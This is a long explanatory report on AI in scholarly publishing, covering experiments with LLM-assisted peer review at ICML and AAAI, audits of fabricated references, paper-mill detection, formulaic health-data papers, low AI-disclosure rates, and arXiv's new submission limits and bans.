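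Kim and colleagues' own experiment, at ICML 2026, tested two rules for referees' use of LLMs. The strict rule was the ban described above. The permissive rule let referees use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the strict rule, and did so for 29% of papers. The organisers then chose a tenth of the remaining papers (1,686) at random and moved them to the strict rule.

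The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive rule. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. However, an earlier experiment found that people prefer longer reviews even when the extra text adds nothing.

How much this reveals about LLMs depends on how many referees the rules affected. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some willing referees to a rule and compared their scores on the same 940 papers. The average difference was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 either way. In the survey, 91.5% of referees under the permissive rule reported using an LLM, compared with 22.5% under the strict one. If the rules changed the behaviour of 69% of referees, as that gap suggests, the effect on their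 scores was at most about 0.1 points. But Pangram classed 48% of reviews under the strict rule as human-written and 35% under the permissive rule. If the rules changed how only 13% of referees worked, the effect on their scores could be more than half a point, enough to matter for a borderline paper. The experiment shows that permitting limited help makes little difference to a conference's decisions, but it can't show that LLM judgements are harmless.

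### An AI review for every paper

For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Every paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

The system used GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages, covering its framing of the problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and could search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits.

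Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews from −2 to 2 on nine qualities, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six. They were 0.67 points ahead on spotting technical errors and 0.61 ahead on raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They scored worse on the other three because respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more bad suggestions. In written comments, respondents complained most often about poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

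Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. The mix of people rating AI reviews also differed from the mix rating human reviews. About 70% of the ratings of AI reviews came from committee members, while 65% of the ratings of human reviews came from authors, who may resent a referee who rejected their paper. Committee members showed a weaker preference for AI reviews. Of them, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human referee would probably have caught, and 47% agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to notice.

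Only 14% of committee members said the AI review changed their view of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so the trial had no comparison group and can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

### Planted errors, repeated scores and misleading papers

A more objective test is to put a known error into a paper and see whether the reviewer finds it. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM insert errors into papers from the previous AAAI conference, producing 783 altered papers. They compared the conference's system with a single prompt asking the LLM for a review.

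| Where the error was | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% found | 67% found |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

A referee who pastes a paper into a chatbot gets results closer to those in the middle column. Even the full system missed more than a third of the errors, and it left some that it had found out of the final review. The stage that examined significance caught 53% of the errors of that kind, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Human referees can do much worse on hidden flaws. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. People might do better on the AAAI errors, which may be more obvious.

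The test with planted errors doesn't penalize false objections, so a system that objected to every sentence would find every error. In the audit on astrophysics papers, most systems had false-objection rates below 9%. Even at 9%, 61% of reviews with ten objections would contain at least one false objection, which an author or editor would have to identify.

AI reviewers also don't always give the same paper the same score. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which models scored the same ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores all ten times for 56.5% of papers. This is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would give ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers. However, it measures consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

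AI reviewers have agreed poorly with human decisions in some tests. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on language processing. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. The comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical, and they may not have been, because researchers might be more willing to share drafts of accepted papers. The researchers also gave the models no target for how many to accept. Models that accept too many papers could still rank them usefully, but Verma's figures don't show whether these models did.

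Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues found in *Justice in Judgment* (2026) that AI reviewers also favoured papers from highly ranked institutions in controlled tests that changed only the information about the authors. Conferences that hide authors' names remove much of this risk, but many journals reveal them to referees.

Authors can also deliberately mislead an AI reviewer by shaping a manuscript to influence the software without improving the research. Ananya's (2026) report on the problem in *Science News* is titled *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A tenth of the 448 social media posts that Chakravorti and colleagues analysed discussed such manipulation. Editors can clean files before software reads them and have a person check any unusually favourable review, but both take time that the AI was supposed to save.

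### Screen, assistant, replacement or ban

The case for AI as a first screen is strongest when it looks for errors and a person decides what to do about them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious error, and a system finds 64% of those errors but raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound papers. It will flag 128 flawed papers and 40 sound ones. An editor can look through 168 reports in a few days, but a system that rejected papers automatically would reject the 40 sound ones too. Authors can also run the screen themselves. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, and did not show it to referees. A screen that judged merit would be much harder to defend, because the models in Verma's test accepted so many papers.

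The ICLR trial's results and the views of many researchers support using AI to assist referees. Chakravorti and colleagues found broad agreement that it may help referees write clearly and organise their comments, while people should judge novelty and decide on acceptance. Keeping referees within such limits is difficult. At ICML, 36.5% of surveyed referees under the permissive rule admitted to at least one use that it forbade. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, argues for bringing AI into peer review openly, partly because referees already use it covertly. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, is testing open use. Its volunteers review some papers alone, some with a built-in LLM and some with an LLM plus structured guidance, and the conference records every exchange. There are no results yet, and nobody else has compared these options directly. NeurIPS meanwhile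 forbids referees to share submissions with LLMs it has not approved.

The best evidence for replacing referees is that AAAI's respondents preferred the AI reviews on most measures, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, thinks conferences should either automate reviewing completely, if AI judgement is good enough, or punish fully AI-written reviews, if human judgement matters, because otherwise AI-written reviews will crowd out human ones. He adds that finding out whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. That isn't true of every objection, since an editor can confirm a wrong equation in minutes without reading the rest of the paper. It is true of a verdict on novelty, where AAAI's respondents found the AI weakest.

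ICML's two rules produced nearly the same decisions, so supporters of a ban can't point to better ones. Their better argument is about consent and responsibility. Many authors don't want a chatbot to read their unpublished work, and ICML's *LLM Policy* aimed in part to respect that. PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, expects people to author all reviews but wants a policy that makes AI use visible without being punitive (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). A ban also reduces AI use without ending it. ICML's arrangement has the advantage of letting authors who care ask for human referees, and the conference had enough willing referees to offer this.

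### When the same models write and judge

The AAAI test may overstate what an AI reviewer would find in future, because it used errors inserted into finished papers, and authors can now run a similar system before they submit. Suppose 1,000 papers each contain one error and the system finds 64% of such errors. If authors fix everything it finds, the journal still receives 360 papers with an error. A reviewer with the same success rate but unrelated blind spots would catch about 230 of those errors and leave 130. The same system would catch almost none except those it had missed by chance the first time, and its clean report might reassure the editor. Using a model from another company would help only partly, because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated.

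A further worry is that LLMs will favour text like their own. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and LLM-assisted reviews at first seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers. The same pattern can arise if LLM-assisted referees are only more lenient towards weak papers and more of the LLM-assisted papers are weak. Suppose all referees give strong papers a 6, but human referees give weak papers a 4 and LLM-assisted referees give them a 5. If 20% of human-written papers and 60% of LLM-assisted papers are weak, LLM-assisted referees will raise the average score by 0.2 points for human-written papers and 0.6 points for LLM-assisted ones. A test for favouritism therefore has to compare papers of equal quality.

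Such leniency would still do harm, because it would reward the papers that most need scrutiny. Authors may also learn what AI reviewers like and write for them, as some AAAI respondents feared. Human referees are then most useful for checks that an author's LLM has not already made, such as whether the data could support the conclusion. AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* tended to neglect that part of the job.

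## Fabricated references, paper mills and automated error checking

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Anyone can check in about a minute whether a cited paper exists, but referees seldom do, and authors who take references from an LLM don't always do it either. Because this check is quick, fabricated references are one of the few kinds of error that researchers can count across millions of papers.

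### One paper in 277

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one such count in a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet* titled *Fabricated citations*. They found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

The team studied 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to HealthDay, about 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. The team left out the other 23% of references.

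CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team identified fake references. Suppose a paper cites an article on bladder surgery, but the identifier in the reference belongs to a study of asthma. The software detects that the two titles differ, excludes mismatches that look like formatting problems, and searches for the surgery title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counts the reference as an error if any of them lists the title, and as a fabrication if none does.

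The check found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. The team estimated the software's precision at 91%, so about 360 of these may be real works. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed. That number could be large, because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier, and the count includes a fabricated reference only if a person or program attached a real paper's identifier to it.

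### A much larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a sample of PubMed Central, including references without identifiers. Some real works are missing from every database, and software misreads some titles, so a small share of references always fails to match. That share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate and counted only the later excess as fabricated. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but can't identify which ones.

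By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references that year.

The two audits' rates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of nearly 30. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample averaged 51 references, so their rate of 0.27% means one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the end of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or one for every 195. Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers, which probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because they count only invented titles, but an increase in citations of real works missing from the databases would inflate it.

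In both audits, the sharpest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take months to publish a paper, so LLM-assisted work from 2023 would appear late. But the rise came at the same time on preprint servers, which post papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect newer LLM tools that search the web and compile reference lists. On arXiv, subfields with more LLM-style writing also had more fabricated references (correlation of 0.44). Neither team claims to know what caused any particular fabricated reference.

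Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. Of the papers Topaz and colleagues identified, 91% had one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few untraceable references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1. Many authors apparently accept a list of mostly real suggestions without checking each one. These authors tend to be less experienced. Last authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. When a fabricated reference named a real scientist, it was usually a prolific one, so already well-known scientists received credit for nonexistent work.

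Existing checks stop few of these references. arXiv's moderators reject manuscripts with a high rate of fabricated references more often than other manuscripts, but they don't audit reference lists. About 79% of the non-existent references got past them. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and 85% of the fabricated references remained after peer review and editing.

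Fake references can also become harder to detect as they spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and entries that lead to no real publication have multiplied since 2024. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so a fake that enough authors copy will pass their test.

### Audits that find fakes where there are none

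A January 2026 preprint by İlter reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of LLM research were untraceable. In November, İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

The original audit had read the references from PDF files. Text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces, so an identifier can run into the next word, and a search for it then fails. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter repeated the work from the authors' source files and reviewed the 326 doubtful references individually with help from Claude. None of the 939 supposed phantoms matched a reference that turned out to be fabricated.

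Nine of the 13 real fabrications combined parts of genuine publications. One gave the correct arXiv identifier of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and added words to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier works would approve it. An automatic comparison of author names caught two of the nine.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm 30 as fabricated. At the field's main conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

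Fabricated references have also appeared in papers at leading AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five referees had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

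### What a fake reference says about the rest of the paper

A fake reference shows that none of the authors looked up that source, though it doesn't always undermine the findings. One invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study may not affect the results. But a review article has little evidence besides its references, so a review with many invented ones is unreliable. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. Topaz and colleagues describe a 2025 paper on surgical techniques in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented. Each was on the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists.

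There is some evidence that fake references accompany other problems. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected for any reason had 4.5 times the rate of fake references found in accepted ones. In İlter's sample, the two papers with the most fabrications also had unusually many other reference errors.

Editors disagree about what to do with papers that contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want every such paper retracted because authors are responsible for the entire text. Topaz would retract a paper only when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise correct it openly. PLOS, a publisher, does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires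 intent. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* is stricter about papers in which citations function as data. arXiv has started to ban authors over fabricated references. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called fabricated references "low-hanging fruit". LLMs also supply real references that don't support the claim, which he considers a bigger problem because nobody can yet detect them on a large scale.

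### Paper mills before and after ChatGPT

Some fabricated references come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced or fake papers. In *The Lancet*'s data, the same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. But paper mills are older than LLMs, and researchers were already reporting them in the 2010s. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspect papers and closed 19 journals after buying a rival, Hindawi.

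Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tried to measure how common paper-mill articles are in one field. Mills often reuse the same sentences and change only the gene or the type of cancer, so the researchers trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and as many presumably genuine ones. The model flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. A flag means only that the title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill articles.

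The model caught 87% of the paper-mill articles in two tests on papers it had not seen. It wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other, a small difference that matters a great deal when most papers are genuine. At 4%, about 98,000 flags would be false, about 62% of all flags would be right, and the estimated share of cancer papers from mills would be about 7%. At 1%, about 91% of the flags would be right, and the estimated share would be about 10%. Scancar and colleagues themselves calculate that about 30% of the flags are false if a tenth of cancer papers are fake.

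The true rate of false flags may be higher than in either test. The genuine papers came mainly from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions and four leading journals. Only 5% of those used for training came from mainland China, whereas Chinese institutions account for 68% of the flagged papers. The tests included few honest but routine studies from Chinese hospitals, which are much harder to tell from paper-mill products than articles in *Cell* are.

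Scancar and colleagues reply that 90% of the paper-mill articles the model missed were Chinese, which would be odd if it simply penalised Chinese writing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that missed paper-mill articles at random could show the same pattern. Chinese papers made up 47% of the test sets, and half of the test papers came from mills, so if 5% of the genuine papers were Chinese, about 89% of the paper-mill articles must have been.

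The share of papers flagged grew from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. LLMs can't explain this long rise, because the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022, before papers written with ChatGPT could have reached journals in any quantity. The number may have declined slightly since then because publishers got better at screening, mills replaced their templates with LLM text, or PubMed had not finished adding recent papers. The model was trained on older templates, so it can't show whether mills are producing more now.

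### Formulaic papers from open health data

Some mass-produced papers use real data. The US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years for its National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) and publishes the results. The latest survey has more than 700 variables. Anyone can pair one of them with a disease, run a standard analysis and write up the result.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each link a single factor to a single condition. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 from 1 January to 9 October 2024.

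If someone tested 700 variables against depression and none had any real connection with it, about 35 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and each could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each reported a significant link with depression. When they corrected for 28 tests of the same question, 13 of the links remained significant. The real number of tests is unknown, and fewer links would remain significant if researchers had tried many variables that they never reported.

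Authors can also choose which survey years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only part of the available data. Two of those ten studied the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020.

Several of the same researchers extended the search to 36 health data sets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026). They forecast the number of papers using each data set from its trend between 2014 and 2022. For nine data sets, the number of papers in 2025 exceeded the forecast by more than chance would explain. Together, these nine were used in 23,005 papers, 11,577 more than expected and three times as many as in 2022. The number of papers mentioning "genomics", used as a comparison, rose by a factor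 of 1.4. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database that includes death records, 69% had "trends" in the title, up from 20%.

The dates only partly fit an explanation based on LLMs. Papers on NHANES had already multiplied in 2022, though ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Free software for downloading and analysing the survey was also available before ChatGPT. The surge began at different times for different data sets, in 2023 for NHANES, in 2024 for a database of drug side effects and in 2025 for CDC WONDER. That looks like people copying a method that works, with LLMs speeding up the writing. Spick and colleagues say they can't tell a paper mill from many individuals who each use an LLM. Some of the growth is probably legitimate, since UK Biobank, one of the nine data sets, has released new data.

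China's share of papers using the nine data sets rose from 27% to 45%, but the practice is not confined to China. American authors account for most of the growth in papers using TriNetX, a database of patient records, and many of those papers are intended for conferences.

### One disclosure in a thousand papers

If authors declared their use of AI, readers and editors would know which papers needed a closer look. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in *PNAS*, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and most of those required disclosure. Yet a full-text analysis of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 found only 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI use. AI-style writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

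The 0.1% is a share of all papers, including those whose authors didn't use AI. If authors had used AI in a fifth of the 75,000 papers, the 76 disclosures would cover about 0.5% of that fifth. That is still very low, and below the 1.5% that Castellacci and colleagues cite for medical manuscripts. Some authors may also have disclosed AI use only to the journal, which a search of the published text would miss.

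The study is less informative about whether the policies work. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answer a critic who raised the timing of the policies and the delay before papers appear. They acknowledge that they can't compare papers from before and after each journal adopted its policy, because they don't know the adoption dates. They say they wanted to know whether the current system had produced restraint or openness, and that it had not.

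*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% said they had not done so but would be willing to.

### Software that checks references

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. An LLM alone is a poor tool for this. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 LLMs averaged 38% accuracy at judging whether citations were valid, which is worse than guessing. Tools that search databases do better. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had already checked by hand, 33 of which had a problem such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a dead identifier.

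| Tool | Problems found, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Nearly a third of the references in this test had problems, far more than in an ordinary paper. In a paper with 40 sound references, RefChecker would wrongly flag about 20 at the rate in the table, and HalluCiteChecker about 11. An editor who saw that many false alarms on every manuscript would soon ignore the warnings. Some of the false alarms come from misread PDF files, the fault that spoiled İlter's original audit, so the tools should do better when publishers give them the references as structured data. The sample is also small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document.

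### Base rates and the cost of checking

The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for mistakes in a paper's methods or calculations. Suppose that 5% of papers contain a serious error, and that a tool catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. Among 1,000 papers, the tool would flag 40 of the 50 with an error and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, would be correct.

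Such a tool can still save a lot of work. If a specialist needs two hours to decide whether a paper has a serious error, checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or 40 for each error found. Checking only the 135 flagged papers would take 270 hours, or about seven for each error found, but would miss ten errors. The computing costs much less than the specialist's time. AAAI's review system, for example, cost under $1 a paper.

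Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every error. If the tool caught all 50 errors but still flagged 10% of sound papers, 34% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 40 but flagged only 2% of sound papers, 68% would be. Screening also works better where errors are common. If one in five papers had a serious error, two-thirds of the original tool's flags would be correct, so formulaic health papers may be a better place to start than a leading journal. Running a second tool on the flagged papers would also help if it made different mistakes.

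A tool with many false alarms is better suited to authors than to editors, because an author knows her own paper and can dismiss a mistaken objection in a minute. An editor would have to work out whether the objection was right, and a wrong accusation could damage someone's career. Three journals now use Scancar and colleagues' model on submissions, and they never reject a paper because of a flag alone.

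Repeating a calculation gives better evidence than an LLM's opinion of it, as Chandra and colleagues' corrected answer key and Renault and colleagues' critique of the *Science* study both show. After a reader asked how two of the published numbers fitted together, İlter went back to the archived data and found that some of the original statistics could not be reproduced.

An AI agent could do much of the mechanical work on a larger scale. Because NHANES is public, an agent could repeat each of the 341 analyses with every available survey year and list the links that disappear. A statistician would still have to check each mismatch, because the agent might have guessed incorrectly about a step the paper did not describe. Spick and colleagues recommend controlled access to some health data, with researchers registering their analyses in advance. That would slow the production of formulaic papers,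 but it would also make published results harder to verify unless checkers could get access easily.

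## Limits and penalties set by preprint servers, publishers and funders

Restricting access to public health data would slow only one kind of paper, but preprint servers and publishers are receiving more papers of nearly every kind. Some now limit how many a person can submit or penalise people who submit careless work.

### How fast submissions have grown

arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double before September 2024 and only two years to double again, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the post that announced the server's latest limit.

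| Where | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 9,869 (September 2016) | 20,569 (September 2024) | about 10% a year |
| arXiv | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | about 40% a year |
| Elsevier | 3.5 million (2024) | over 4.2 million (2025) | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 | 3.1 million (2025) | over 30% |
| Journals on the ScholarOne system | first quarter of 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | 33% |

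Achim, the source of the publishers' figures, compares them with the growth in scientific publications for much of the twentieth century, which was 4% to 6% a year. The ScholarOne figure comes from *Is Growth Always Good News?* by Dahl (2026), who manages that system. ScholarOne's growth the year before was 17%.

Journal submissions can grow faster than the number of papers, because authors send rejected papers elsewhere. If the average paper went to 2.5 journals instead of 2 before one accepted it, submissions would rise by 25% with no new papers. Authors normally post a paper on arXiv only once, so arXiv's submission figures are easier to interpret.

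Nobody has measured how much of the growth AI caused. At its pre-2024 rate of growth, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,700 fewer than the 40,363 it did receive. AI probably accounts for much of that difference, because some authors use it to work faster and others study it. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. The Shape of Code, a blog, found that the share of software engineering preprints about LLMs was rising fast enough to reach 100% in about 18 months, though its author expects the rise to slow. But submissions to arXiv's other categories also roughly doubled, so the popularity of AI as a subject can't explain most of the growth.

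Faster writing could plausibly explain the rest. 闻乐 describes how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never done. The corrected estimates of how much LLMs raise an arXiv author's output range from about 7% to 25%, which is much too small to explain a doubling, but they cover papers only up to June 2024, before agents could do several hours of work unaided.

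The growth strains moderators as well as servers' budgets. September's submissions to arXiv generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, according to Data & Society, but a polished paper full of citations can now be meaningless, and they often can't tell without reading it carefully. arXiv's rejection rate has climbed since 2023. The engineering server engrXiv now declines about half of what it receives, according to its *Wrap of 2025* (2025).

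### Surveys and first-time authors

arXiv made its first new rule at the end of October 2025. Its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). An LLM can write either kind without anyone doing an experiment, and review articles also have an unusually high rate of fabricated references. The cost falls on honest authors who want to survey a fast-moving subject, because their article may be out of date by the time referees have approved it. The rule also passes the checking to journals and conferences, which are already short of referees.

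Until January 2026, someone with a university email address could post on arXiv for the first time without further checks. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026).

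Endorsers now do some of the screening. Monperrus receives many requests and blames generative AI for some of the increase. He makes strangers pass three checks, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can probably get an endorsement in a day, but a student at a university where nobody uses arXiv has to persuade a stranger. The rule doesn't stop established authors from posting too much, because people who have already posted in a section don't need an endorsement there.

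### A one-year ban for unchecked text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. His examples include invented references and remarks the LLM left in the text, such as a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

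This rule avoids the main weakness of AI-text detectors because arXiv doesn't have to decide who wrote the prose. A scientist who uses an LLM to correct her English has little to fear if she reads the result. Software flags suspect papers and readers can report others, but a moderator has to document the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, according to Particle News. Authors can appeal. A fraudster can still avoid a penalty by deleting the LLM's remarks and checking that every reference exists.

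Dietterich said that, after the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv asks this of some authors, depending on the offence, and typically stops after three such papers.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be authors. A statistician who contributed one analysis could therefore lose a year because a colleague pasted in a reference list. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations of thousands of people, and lets the collaboration find and punish the member at fault. Sigurðsson says that outsiders have sometimes posted papers under a collaboration's name without telling it.

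Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply that authors post thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references on arXiv each year. If there were 5,000 and each took two hours to handle, including appeals, arXiv would need 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time staff. If it pursued only a few cases, the threat would be weak. If each offending paper had a one-in-20 chance of leading to a ban, someone who posted ten in a year would have a 60% chance of avoiding one.

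Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban because research has many rules and few ways to enforce them, and because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. But a mill sells authorship to many customers, so arXiv may ban the customers while the mill finds new ones. A customer who wanted only one paper also loses much less from a year's ban than a physicist whose field reads arXiv daily.

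### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month across all subjects. It has also allowed each person only three submissions in process at a time since 2024. A rejected paper counts toward the monthly limit because moderators have already spent time on it, but a paper does not count if its submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it.

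Moderators used to slow down individual submitters at their own discretion (Gault 2026). Boboris explains that this worked because there was an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. arXiv no longer knows what rate is reasonable, and describes the cap as a stopgap while it works this out and improves its moderation tools. Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in the announcement that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks.

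The cap also makes researchers choose among their own papers. Someone who has finished five papers but may submit only two probably knows better than any moderator which two are best. Submission fees could have a similar effect, but poorer researchers would find them harder to pay.

arXiv also complains of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several articles. Replacing a paper that is already on the server doesn't use up a place, although arXiv allows only one replacement a week after the fifth version. An author who adds a new result to an existing preprint therefore keeps both places for other work, which gives her a reason not to slice.

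### Submitters, authors and investigators

arXiv counts submissions against the person who uploads the paper, not against all its authors. Suppose five people work together and put all five names on everything they write. If they take turns to submit, they can post ten papers a month. Under a limit of two per author, they could post only two. A researcher who works alone can post two under either rule.

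The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting papers, and arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit. Paper mills can also take turns. The cap therefore most restricts people who work alone, including honest ones.

Counting every author would close this gap but would also restrict many people who have done nothing wrong. Even before ChatGPT, more than 9,000 people had published at least 72 papers in a single year, according to Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*. That is six a month, three times a monthly limit of two per author. Some of these people may have contributed little to their papers, but others belong to large teams that publish constantly. A physicist on such a team could reach her limit through papers that her colleagues wrote.

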